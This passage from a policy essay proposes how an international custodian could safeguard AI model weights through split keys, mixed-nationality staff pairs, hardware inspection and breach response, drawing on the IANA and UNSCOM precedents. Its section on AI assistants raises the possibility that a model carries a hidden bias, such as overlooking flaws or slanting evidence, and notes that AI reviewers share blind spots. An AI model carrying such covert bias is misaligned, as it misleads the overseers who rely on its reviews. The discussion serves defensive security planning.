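Honest holders can also block a release by being unavailable. If each has a one in ten chance of being ill, unreachable or forbidden to travel, the chance that too few are available is again 0.83 per cent. Requiring every share would make a blocked release far more likely. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that an association of professional cryptographers had to void its 2025 election because it had split the key among three trustees and required all three parts, and one trustee lost his. Turner reported that the association then adopted a threshold of two out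 of three.

### The internet's root key

The internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, already depends on a key controlled in this way. This root key underpins the digital signatures that show the system's answers are genuine. IANA, the body that coordinates the system, uses the key at two secure sites. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers for each use. A separate group of seven people holds shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore that key.

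None of these people may work for the organisations that run the root. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the group should have the widest possible geographical and cultural mix, and candidates must pass a background check. The officers use the key in front of witnesses. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the device that holds the key never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

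IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current holders by country. Two of the seven backup shares are held by people listed under the United States, and one each by people listed under New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. The three holders from Five Eyes countries could not restore the key themselves, but they could block its restoration, since the other four would be too few. The list may not show nationality, because one IANA page says that IANA publishes each person's country of residence, while its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says country of citizenship. A custodian would need to record both residence and citizenship.

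IANA's safeguards for backup shares are also worth copying. Once a year, each holder proves that they still have their share by sending a photograph of it beside a secret phrase. If holders lose more than one share, IANA starts planning to split the key again.

The precedent is weaker in other ways. IANA can replace a stolen root key, but a custodian cannot recall stolen weights. IANA also requires only that its staff can arrange a session at thirty days' notice, which is longer than the entire nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026. A custodian's key holders would need to be able to meet within two or three days. Both of the root key's sites are in the United States, and the contract for running them forbids moving either one abroad, so a single government could close both even though the key holders come from many countries.

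### Where to keep the files and shares

A threshold scheme lets a custodian apply the IAEA Statute's rule on spreading stored material across countries to model weights. The custodian could have three sites in three countries, each with a complete encrypted copy of every model and three of the nine key shares, with any six shares enough to decrypt. A host state that seized its site would have the encrypted models but only half of the shares it needed. The other two sites would have six shares between them, so the custodian could still carry out a release.

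Any two of the three host states could unlock everything by acting together, so the three should not be close allies. If the custodian lost two sites, it could no longer unlock its copies and would have to ask the depositor for a new copy, which the depositor's government might forbid.

Two other parts of Article IX would work badly for weights. One lets a member that makes nuclear material available to the IAEA keep storing it at home. With weights, this would leave the custodian's copy under the control of the government most likely to cut off access. The other bars members from requiring the agency to keep their material separate. A weight custodian should instead give every model its own key, so that unlocking one would not expose the rest.

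### Pairing staff of different nationalities

Splitting keys does not limit what a technician can do while replacing a disk or installing an update, so the custodian should require two people of different nationalities for that work, each with the power to stop it.

The custodian cannot pair staff at random, because a government with two agents among them could wait until they were on shift together. If there were forty staff, four from each of ten states, each person would have three compatriots among 39 colleagues, so a random pair would share a nationality 7.7 per cent of the time. With one pair on each of three daily shifts, compatriots would be alone with the machines on about 84 shifts a year. If three of the ten states were close allies, the share of pairs from the same state or alliance would rise to 13.8 per cent.

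Forty people can form 780 pairs, of which 60 share a nationality. The custodian could exclude those 60 and any pairs from allied states, draw each shift's pair at random from the rest, and announce it shortly before the shift. An agent would then have little chance to choose a partner or win one over in advance.

The second person also has to understand what the first is doing. This is harder to arrange for the specialists, who come from fewer countries. Among twenty specialists, say eight Americans, six Chinese, three Britons and three French, a random pair would come from the same country 26 per cent of the time. The custodian could pair a specialist with a systems engineer from another country, but an engineer who can't tell a repair from sabotage wouldn't know when to step in. The custodian should therefore train the systems engineers on the machines they will watch and let them halt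 work until they get an explanation they can follow.

Keeping a pair of staff at one position day and night takes about ten people, so the custodian should have few tasks that require access to the machines.

### When the model runs

These measures protect a model only while it is in storage. A computer needs the weights in its memory to run the model, so everything the custodian has divided comes together on machines that somebody designed, built and maintains. This happens at least once for each deposit, when staff test the model. Six honest key holders from six countries could unlock a model onto a server that secretly copies it.

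Confidential computing reduces this risk. As *AI Security Priorities* explains, a chip can decrypt and process data in an area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and can issue a signed proof of which program is running there. Key holders could refuse to contribute their shares until they had checked that proof. The paper names products already sold by Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon.

All four companies are American. By default, the vendor also manages the keys behind the proof, so a Chinese depositor would have to trust an American company as well as the custodian's technicians. The paper adds that these products were not built to withstand sustained attacks from the most capable adversaries. Even the best installations depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

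One proposed alternative is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store and run a model inside one sealed case. It would have no operating system, and nothing could leave it except the model's answers. *AI Security Priorities* judged in July 2026 that a complete module was probably several years from production. Leading firms estimated that tamper resistance good enough to stop a state would take between eighteen months and four years to develop. Even a perfect module would not fully protect the model, because someone who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation, so the custodian should protect its test results as carefully as its keys.

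*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a cheaper device, an enclosure around an existing chip that destroys the chip if anyone interferes with it. The paper estimates that one version might take less than two years to design and test, though most of its other proposals need years of research. It calls a data centre that rival states all trust "a tall order", but argues that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. This is encouraging for a custodian, which can let inspectors see much more than a government would because it owns its building and has no weapons programme to hide.

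Until better hardware exists, the custodian should test models on machines with no network connection, have two staff members of different nationalities watch each test, and shred the disks afterwards. It should also run each model as rarely as possible.

### Equipment supplied by one state

UNSCOM let American technicians build its camera relays, and they hid antennas inside. A custodian that refuses lent technicians could still be given equipment with antennas already hidden in it. Article X of the IAEA Statute allows members to make equipment available to the agency and sets no conditions for checking it. A custodian should decline such gifts and buy from ordinary commercial stock.

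The custodian should then dismantle some of the equipment it buys. Suppose it orders twenty servers and takes apart five chosen at random. If the supplier has altered all twenty, the inspectors have five chances to notice. If the supplier has altered only one, there is a 25 per cent chance that it is among the five. The custodian should draw lots to decide which of the remaining fifteen will handle weights, so that a supplier cannot know in advance which machine to alter.

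Founding states should be able to send engineers to watch the server inspections, since nobody will examine an American server more thoroughly than a Chinese engineer, or a Chinese server more thoroughly than an American one. Only the custodian's own staff should handle the tools, because a visiting engineer could easily plant a device. These joint inspections should finish before any weights arrive. Two employees of different nationalities would then close each server case with numbered, signed seals, much as IANA requires for the bags that hold its backups. A mixed pair would also inspect and reseal the case after every repair. If a repair needs the manufacturer's engineer, the pair should stay in the room, and no part that has held data should leave the building.

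Inspection will not find a change inside a chip with billions of transistors. The custodian can make such a change less useful by testing American models on American chips and Chinese models on Chinese chips. A leak would then mainly benefit the state where the model was made, which has easier ways to get the model. But a French model would still have to run on another country's chips. The state that made the chips could also falsify a test to help one of its companies pass off an older model as its best.

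Software is somewhat easier to check. Two teams of different nationalities can each turn the same source code into a working program and compare the results, which should match exactly. A difference means one team has made a mistake or slipped something in. The comparison won't reveal a flaw in the source code itself, so people from several states should read the parts that handle keys. Several officials should have to approve each update before it goes onto a machine, under a threshold like the one for unlocking a model.

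A custodian may have to begin with one country's suppliers. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how states shared the first global satellite network. A company created by the US government managed the network from 1964. The other members accepted this partly because the founding agreement obliged everyone to renegotiate, and under the new terms of 1973 the organisation took over management by 1979. A treaty could similarly set a date by which the custodian must have a second supplier. However, fifteen years of dependence would be too long for a custodian, because a model copied in the first year could not be uncopied. It should therefore accept no weights until its own staff can maintain the machines.

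### AI assistants

The custodian's staff would presumably use AI assistants to write software, search logs and summarise evidence about a release. The leading assistants come from American and Chinese companies. If an assistant runs on its maker's servers, any questions and code that staff give it go there too, and the maker's government might demand to see them. For anything sensitive, the custodian should run an openly published model on its own machines and give it no access to keys or the internet.

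Running the assistant locally doesn't reveal whether its training left it with a hidden bias. The bias could be as small as a habit of overlooking one kind of flaw, or of describing one government's evidence as slightly stronger than it is. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI agents reviewing each other's work give weaker protection than two people do, because systems trained on similar data tend to share blind spots and the same misleading input can fool both. An AI assistant should therefore never count as one of the two people in a pair. Its permissions should cover one task at a time and expire when the task is done.

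*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their users except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. A custodian's statute could be such a treaty, and an assistant built this way would refuse to help an engineer copy a model. Forethought's draft treaty has a related clause that the project's own AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. Both ideas are attractive, but a refusal would at best be one more obstacle to theft. The custodian would also have to trust that the maker built the assistant as promised, and *Treaty-Following AI* leaves technical hurdles unsolved.

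For release decisions, the assessors could give the same evidence to an American and a Chinese assistant and compare the summaries. Any differences would show them which documents to read most closely. The assessors should still read the documents that the decision depends on, even when the summaries agree.

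## Detecting a breach and responding to it

A custodian that divides control among staff of several nationalities must still watch for breaches and decide in advance how to respond, because those staff can collude or be fooled. UNSCOM had several warnings that American technicians were eavesdropping through its camera network, but none led to an inquiry.

### Warning signs

| Sign | At UNSCOM | At a custodian |
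|---|---|---|
| Unexplained maintenance | The camera-relay designer's repeated trips to Iraq | A repair with no fault report behind it |
| Staff who bypass their supervisor | The designer told the director of operations very little | An engineer who answers questions only from a senior compatriot |
| Unlogged access | None reported | A vault door that opened without a work order |
| Unusual transmissions | Radio bursts when a U-2 flew over | A radio signal from a room that should have none |
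| A state that knows too much | Bombs on the buildings where Saddam Hussein's guards slept | A government that asks about an unpublished test result |

Restrictions on who could take part were another visible sign. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that when the United States took over UNSCOM's own eavesdropping in 1998, it admitted only people with American security clearances. Vest and Madsen add that the eavesdropping agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share those clearances. One government was therefore deciding which nationalities could work on a UN operation. A custodian should treat any such condition as a breach in itself, however sensible the security reason sounds.

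Most of the signs at UNSCOM were easy to explain away, because engineers are often bad at paperwork and relay stations are supposed to transmit. UNSCOM was also recording Iraqi radio traffic with its chairman's approval, which made an unfamiliar signal less surprising. Charles Duelfer, its American deputy chairman, argued in a 2000 United Nations oral history interview that recording signals was no different in principle from taking photographs from the air. But an organisation that does its own eavesdropping cannot assume that a hidden receiver belongs to an intruder.

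Different people also saw different signs. Colonel Moore, the director of operations, knew about the designer's trips, technical staff picked up the radio bursts, and Ritter saw something else that worried him. Moore and Ritter both raised concerns, but Washington recalled Moore, and Duelfer advised Ritter to stop investigating.

Nobody outside UNSCOM investigated either. According to Gellman, Kofi Annan called Butler to his home on the weekend after the December 1998 bombing and asked whether the reports of eavesdropping were true, and Butler denied them. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman said the UN had "only rumours". When reporters asked about the camera relays two months later, Annan again deferred to the Security Council but noted that it "has not taken up the matter",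 according to the United Nations' *Transcript of Press Conference by Secretary-General Kofi Annan at Headquarters, 2 March* (1999). Asking Butler was a sensible first step, but he could not have revealed an operation nobody had told him about. The Council could have ordered an inquiry, but the United States could have vetoed it.

The UN could investigate quickly in other cases. In July 1999 Iraq accused a New Zealander of planting boxes of locust eggs in the north of the country. The UN announced an investigation on a Tuesday and found by Friday that neither he nor anyone else connected with the UN had been in the area, according to its *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General*. According to Tavadian, Annan set up an independent committee of 75 people in 2004 after leaked documents exposed bribery in the UN's oil-for-food programme for Iraq. Tracing one man's movements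 is much easier than examining a classified operation, and the committee had the leaked documents to start from. Even so, these cases suggest that the lack of an investigator was a bigger problem for UNSCOM than any lack of evidence.

A custodian should compare its work orders, door records and network traffic every week, and have someone who does not maintain the equipment check its rooms for radio signals. It can trace leaks of confidential papers by changing one harmless detail in each recipient's copy. If a foreign official repeats the detail, the custodian will know whose copy leaked, though not necessarily who leaked it.

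### Reporting and investigation

Some leaks will leave no sign. Ewen Buchanan, UNSCOM's spokesman, whose salary the British government paid, told Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that the flow of information from inspectors to their governments was "impossible to police". He was probably right about private conversations, so a custodian depends heavily on staff who notice something wrong and are willing to report it.

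Staff who suspect a breach need to report to someone who has no reason to protect the suspect. The custodian's members should appoint an investigator for a single six-year term with a fixed budget. The custodian's head should not be able to dismiss or overrule the investigator, who should be able to open a case without permission and read every log. A deputy from a country outside the investigator's alliance should handle any case involving the investigator's compatriots. With one assistant, the office would cost about $750,000 a year at ordinary professional rates.

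The office that handles complaints about staff should be separate from the personnel department. Tavadian reports that in the 1970s Soviet intelligence controlled key parts of the UN's personnel services in New York and Geneva. A complaint about a Soviet official could easily have gone to a Soviet agent.

Contractors and visiting experts should be able to report too. For two years after a report, the custodian should not dismiss or transfer the person who made it, or refuse to renew their contract, unless the investigator agrees. An employee who performs badly might file a report just to keep their job, so the protection should cover only reports made in good faith.

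Reporting a breach may also be a crime in the staff member's home state. An American who exposed a secret American operation could face prosecution in the United States, and Duelfer had warned Ritter of trouble with the FBI. The custodian's treaty should therefore define reporting a breach as an official act, so that the reporter's immunity covers it, although a visit home would still not be safe.

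Going to the press is harder to protect. Peter Galbraith, the American deputy head of the UN mission in Afghanistan, told a newspaper in 2009 that he and his superior disagreed about how to handle electoral fraud. The secretary-general ended his contract, and the UN's tribunal upheld the decision because the mission needed a single policy. A custodian has an even stronger case for discretion, since a news story could reveal its defences. Yet newspapers exposed the operations at UNSCOM after the internal channels had failed. Staff should be free to go to the member states if the investigator has not acted within thirty days, which would give them less reason to call a journalist.

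### Discipline and immunity

A custodian can reprimand, demote or dismiss an employee and cancel deferred pay. An engineer who earned $800,000 a year, with a quarter of it deferred, would lose at most $1 million after five years. Russian intelligence paid NATO's computer specialist five times that amount.

The employee can appeal to an administrative tribunal. The International Labour Organization's tribunal expects proof of misconduct beyond reasonable doubt, while the UN's tribunals expect clear and convincing evidence before they uphold a dismissal. An intelligence report that the employee is not allowed to see would meet neither standard. The custodian should be able to suspend someone's access on suspicion, but should need proof to dismiss them. The UN's lower standard suits the custodian better for dismissals, because a careful spy leaves little evidence.

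A tribunal of this kind cannot send anyone to prison. The custodian would have no police or criminal courts, so it could not search a suspect's flat or stop them from boarding a plane. It would need a state's help for either, and the suspect might claim immunity from that state's courts.

Under a 1946 convention, UN officials have functional immunity, which protects them from national courts for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. The immunity belongs to the UN. The secretary-general has the right and the duty to waive it when it would impede justice, if waiving it does not harm the UN's interests.

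The prosecution of Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev shows why a spy may not be able to use this immunity. The FBI arrested the two Soviet UN officials in May 1978. The Soviet ambassador claimed diplomatic immunity for both because they held the rank of second secretary. The UN's legal counsel described their jobs, in political affairs and in staff training, and said they were on special leave with full pay, but he did not claim immunity for them.

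In *United States v. Enger* (District of New Jersey, 1978), Judge Lacey held that a diplomatic rank given by Moscow had no effect in the United States, which had not accepted either man as a diplomat. As UN employees they had immunity only for official acts, and spying was "of course, not one of the functions" of their jobs, so the UN had no immunity to waive. He drew on earlier rulings about UN employees, including *United States v. Coplon* (Southern District of New York, 1949) and *United States v. Egorov* (Eastern District of New York, 1963).

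Lacey also gave a practical reason for keeping UN staff's immunity narrow. The United States could not approve every foreigner who came to work for the UN, so it let the UN choose its own staff in return for limiting their immunity. A custodian's host state would probably want the same bargain.

A third man arrested with them belonged to the Soviet mission to the UN and had full diplomatic immunity, so the United States could only expel him, according to NISCOM's *Espionage* (1989), a US Navy publication. The court convicted the other two. On 27 April 1979, less than a year after their arrest, President Carter commuted their sentences and they left the country, while Moscow released five prisoners (White House, 1979). The 1946 convention gives the UN's most senior officials the same full immunity as diplomats. A custodian should not give this immunity to anyone who handles keys or weights.

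It may be less obvious whether a custodian's employee was acting officially. Stealing naval secrets was outside a UN training officer's job, but systems engineers copy files as part of their work, so one who copied a model for a home state could claim to have been making a backup. The treaty should therefore state that copying weights without written authority is never an official act.

A government could also abuse the distinction by treating a lawful release as theft and prosecuting the key holders. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that national courts should give the greatest weight to the UN secretary-general's view of whether an act was official. The custodian's treaty should go further and make its tribunal's ruling on that question binding on members' courts.

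### When the state that gained is the only one able to prosecute

The United States prosecuted Enger and Chernyayev because it was the victim and had them in custody. A home state may also prosecute its own national if the spying harmed that state. In 1963 France arrested Georges Pâques, the French deputy director of NATO's press service, for giving NATO secrets to the Soviet Union. A court sentenced him to life in prison, but he served less than seven years before President Pompidou, a former classmate, pardoned him.

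UNSCOM's camera technicians had much less to fear because the United States had sent them. Gellman even withheld the names of the designer and two others at the US government's request.

Suppose an American engineer copies a Chinese model at a custodian's site in Switzerland, gives it to American intelligence, and flies home before anyone notices. Switzerland could prosecute, but the engineer would be in the United States, which gained from the theft. There might therefore be no trial, even if the custodian waived every immunity it has.

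The treaty should oblige members to make the theft of weights a crime and to either prosecute suspects or hand them over. A state that organised a theft might well break this promise too, but the custodian can prove that a government refused to surrender a named person much more easily than it can prove that the government ordered the theft. If every member could prosecute, a suspect would also have to avoid travelling to most member states.

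If the host state gained from the breach, the treaty should let another country's judges hold the trial. Scottish judges tried two Libyans in the Netherlands in 2000 over the Lockerbie bombing, but only after years of sanctions had persuaded Libya to give them up.

### Penalties for states

The mildest response is to protest that the state has broken Article 100(2) or the custodian's version of it. In February 2004 a former British minister said she had seen transcripts of Annan's private conversations, which British intelligence had allegedly obtained. According to RFE/RL (2004), the UN's spokesman replied, "if this is true, please stop it". Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called her claims irresponsible but did not refute them. A protest records the breach but has few consequences for the offending government.

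Publicity does more damage, though often to the wrong party. American officials had weighed the risk of exposure before they hid the antennas, so it must have mattered to them somewhat. IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999) reports that American officials accused Annan's aides of leaking the story. IPS also wrote that spring that the reports had damaged the credibility of Butler and UNSCOM. Exposure did not stop the Soviet Union either. Tavadian says that the number of its spies at the UN kept rising after the defections and arrests of 1978.

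The United States seems to have faced no formal penalty after 1999. The resolution that replaced UNSCOM contained none, as the United Nations (1999) summarised it. The United States did lose politically, since it lost an inspectorate that it had supported for years, and Iraq kept using the affair against it. In September 2002, while Washington was pressing the Council to act against Iraq, Iraq's foreign minister sent the UN a new protest about UNSCOM's espionage. Aldouri (2002), in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, asked the UN to circulate the protest.

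Host states have sometimes penalized suspected spying. In 1986 the United States ordered the Soviet missions to the UN to cut their staff from about 275 to 170, largely because of spying. In early 2022 it expelled twelve Russian diplomats and a UN staff member whom it accused of espionage. But a host state will not punish its own spying, and may not punish that of a close ally.

An organisation can also suspend a member's rights. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council must first have acted against the state, so a permanent member can block the suspension. The IAEA Statute is a better model because it lets two thirds of the voting members suspend a state that persistently breaks the Statute, if the Board recommends it. In 2021 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, suspended Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons. That case involved breaking a weapons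 ban rather than corrupting staff, but it shows that members will sometimes use the power.

A custodian's treaty should allow members to penalise a state for a single proven theft. An independent panel would establish the facts, and two thirds of the other members could then suspend the state's vote, its right to receive releases and its right to propose candidates for senior posts. Its nationals already on the staff should keep their jobs unless they took part in the theft.

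Even so, penalties will probably not deter a determined state. Suppose stolen weights are worth $500 million to a government and the custodian has a 30 per cent chance of proving who took them. The penalty would have to cost the government about $1.7 billion to cancel out the expected gain. Suspension might hurt a small country that badly, but a large depositor could leave the custodian and withhold its future models.

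### The first month after a suspected breach

Suppose a custodian holds twelve models and has nine key holders, any six of whom can unlock a model. Each holder's shares are in a sealed bag in a safe. At 9:00 on a Monday, two employees find that the seal on one bag has the wrong number. The door record shows that the bag's holder entered the vault alone at 19:40 on Friday, without a work order.

Within the first hour, two duty officers of different nationalities should cancel the holder's passes and accounts at every site, stop all unlocking and all work on readable weights, and copy the logs to a site where the holder has never worked. They should call the investigator before they call the holder's manager. The holder should go on leave with full pay, as Enger and Chernyayev did, because the apparent breach may be only a number that somebody wrote down wrong.

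More than 61 hours have passed since the visit, long enough to send a 2.8-terabyte model nine times at one gigabit a second. Over a line throttled to one megabit a second, the holder could have sent only about one per cent of it. Either way, the file would be encrypted and useless without five more shares, unless staff had been testing the model at the time.

By the end of the first day, the custodian should tell every depositor what it found, what it has stopped and when it will report again, but not the holder's name or nationality. The serious drawback is that the holder's home state may then hear of the suspicion and call the holder home. But a depositor that first learned of the breach from a newspaper would probably never deposit another model.

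By the third day, the custodian should replace all 108 key shares, nine for each model. It can do this without restoring any key. In the earlier example, the key was 7, Ana, Ben and Chloe held 10, 2 and 5, and the numbers wrapped round after 10. Suppose Ben is the suspect. The custodian draws a second random line that starts at 0 and rises by, say, 5 at each step, which gives 5, 10 and 4. It adds these to the old shares:

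- Ana's share becomes 10 + 5 = 15, which wraps to 4.
- Ben's share, which goes to his replacement, becomes 2 + 10 = 12, which wraps to 1.
- Chloe's share becomes 5 + 4 = 9.

The key is still 7, because the second line adds nothing at the start. But a thief who combined Ben's old 2 with Chloe's new 9 would get the wrong key, 10. All the holders must destroy their old shares, because anyone with enough of them could still restore the key.

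Like a halt after an unconfirmed warning, this one should end after 72 hours unless the investigator has found further evidence. The eight remaining holders are enough to unlock a model.

During the first week, the investigator should question the holder, count the disks, and check the logs for large transfers and for any test the holder could have reached. If an encrypted copy may have left the building, issuing new shares of the same key is not enough, because that key would still open the copy and a thief might collect six of the new shares over several years. The custodian should then encrypt the model with a new key and destroy every share of the old one, so that nobody could open the stolen file. This would mean decrypting the model at a time when the custodian was unsure whom to trust. Asking the depositor for a fresh copy would be safer, if the depositor's government allowed it.

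By the end of the first month, the investigator should report to the members and the depositors. If the holder is innocent, the custodian should say so in writing to everyone it told, and let the holder return to work. If the holder copied a share, the custodian should begin disciplinary proceedings, ask the host state to prosecute, and protest to any government that the evidence implicates.

These steps can make a lost share useless, because a share has value only while it works with the others. A thief who copied readable weights during a test needs no key, so changing the shares or the key would have no effect on that copy. The custodian could tell the depositor which model was stolen and when, and the depositor could fix any weaknesses that the model's answers might expose and release its successor sooner. The depositor might also want compensation. Training the model may have cost many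 times the custodian's annual payroll, so the member states would have to guarantee the payment before the depositor handed anything over.
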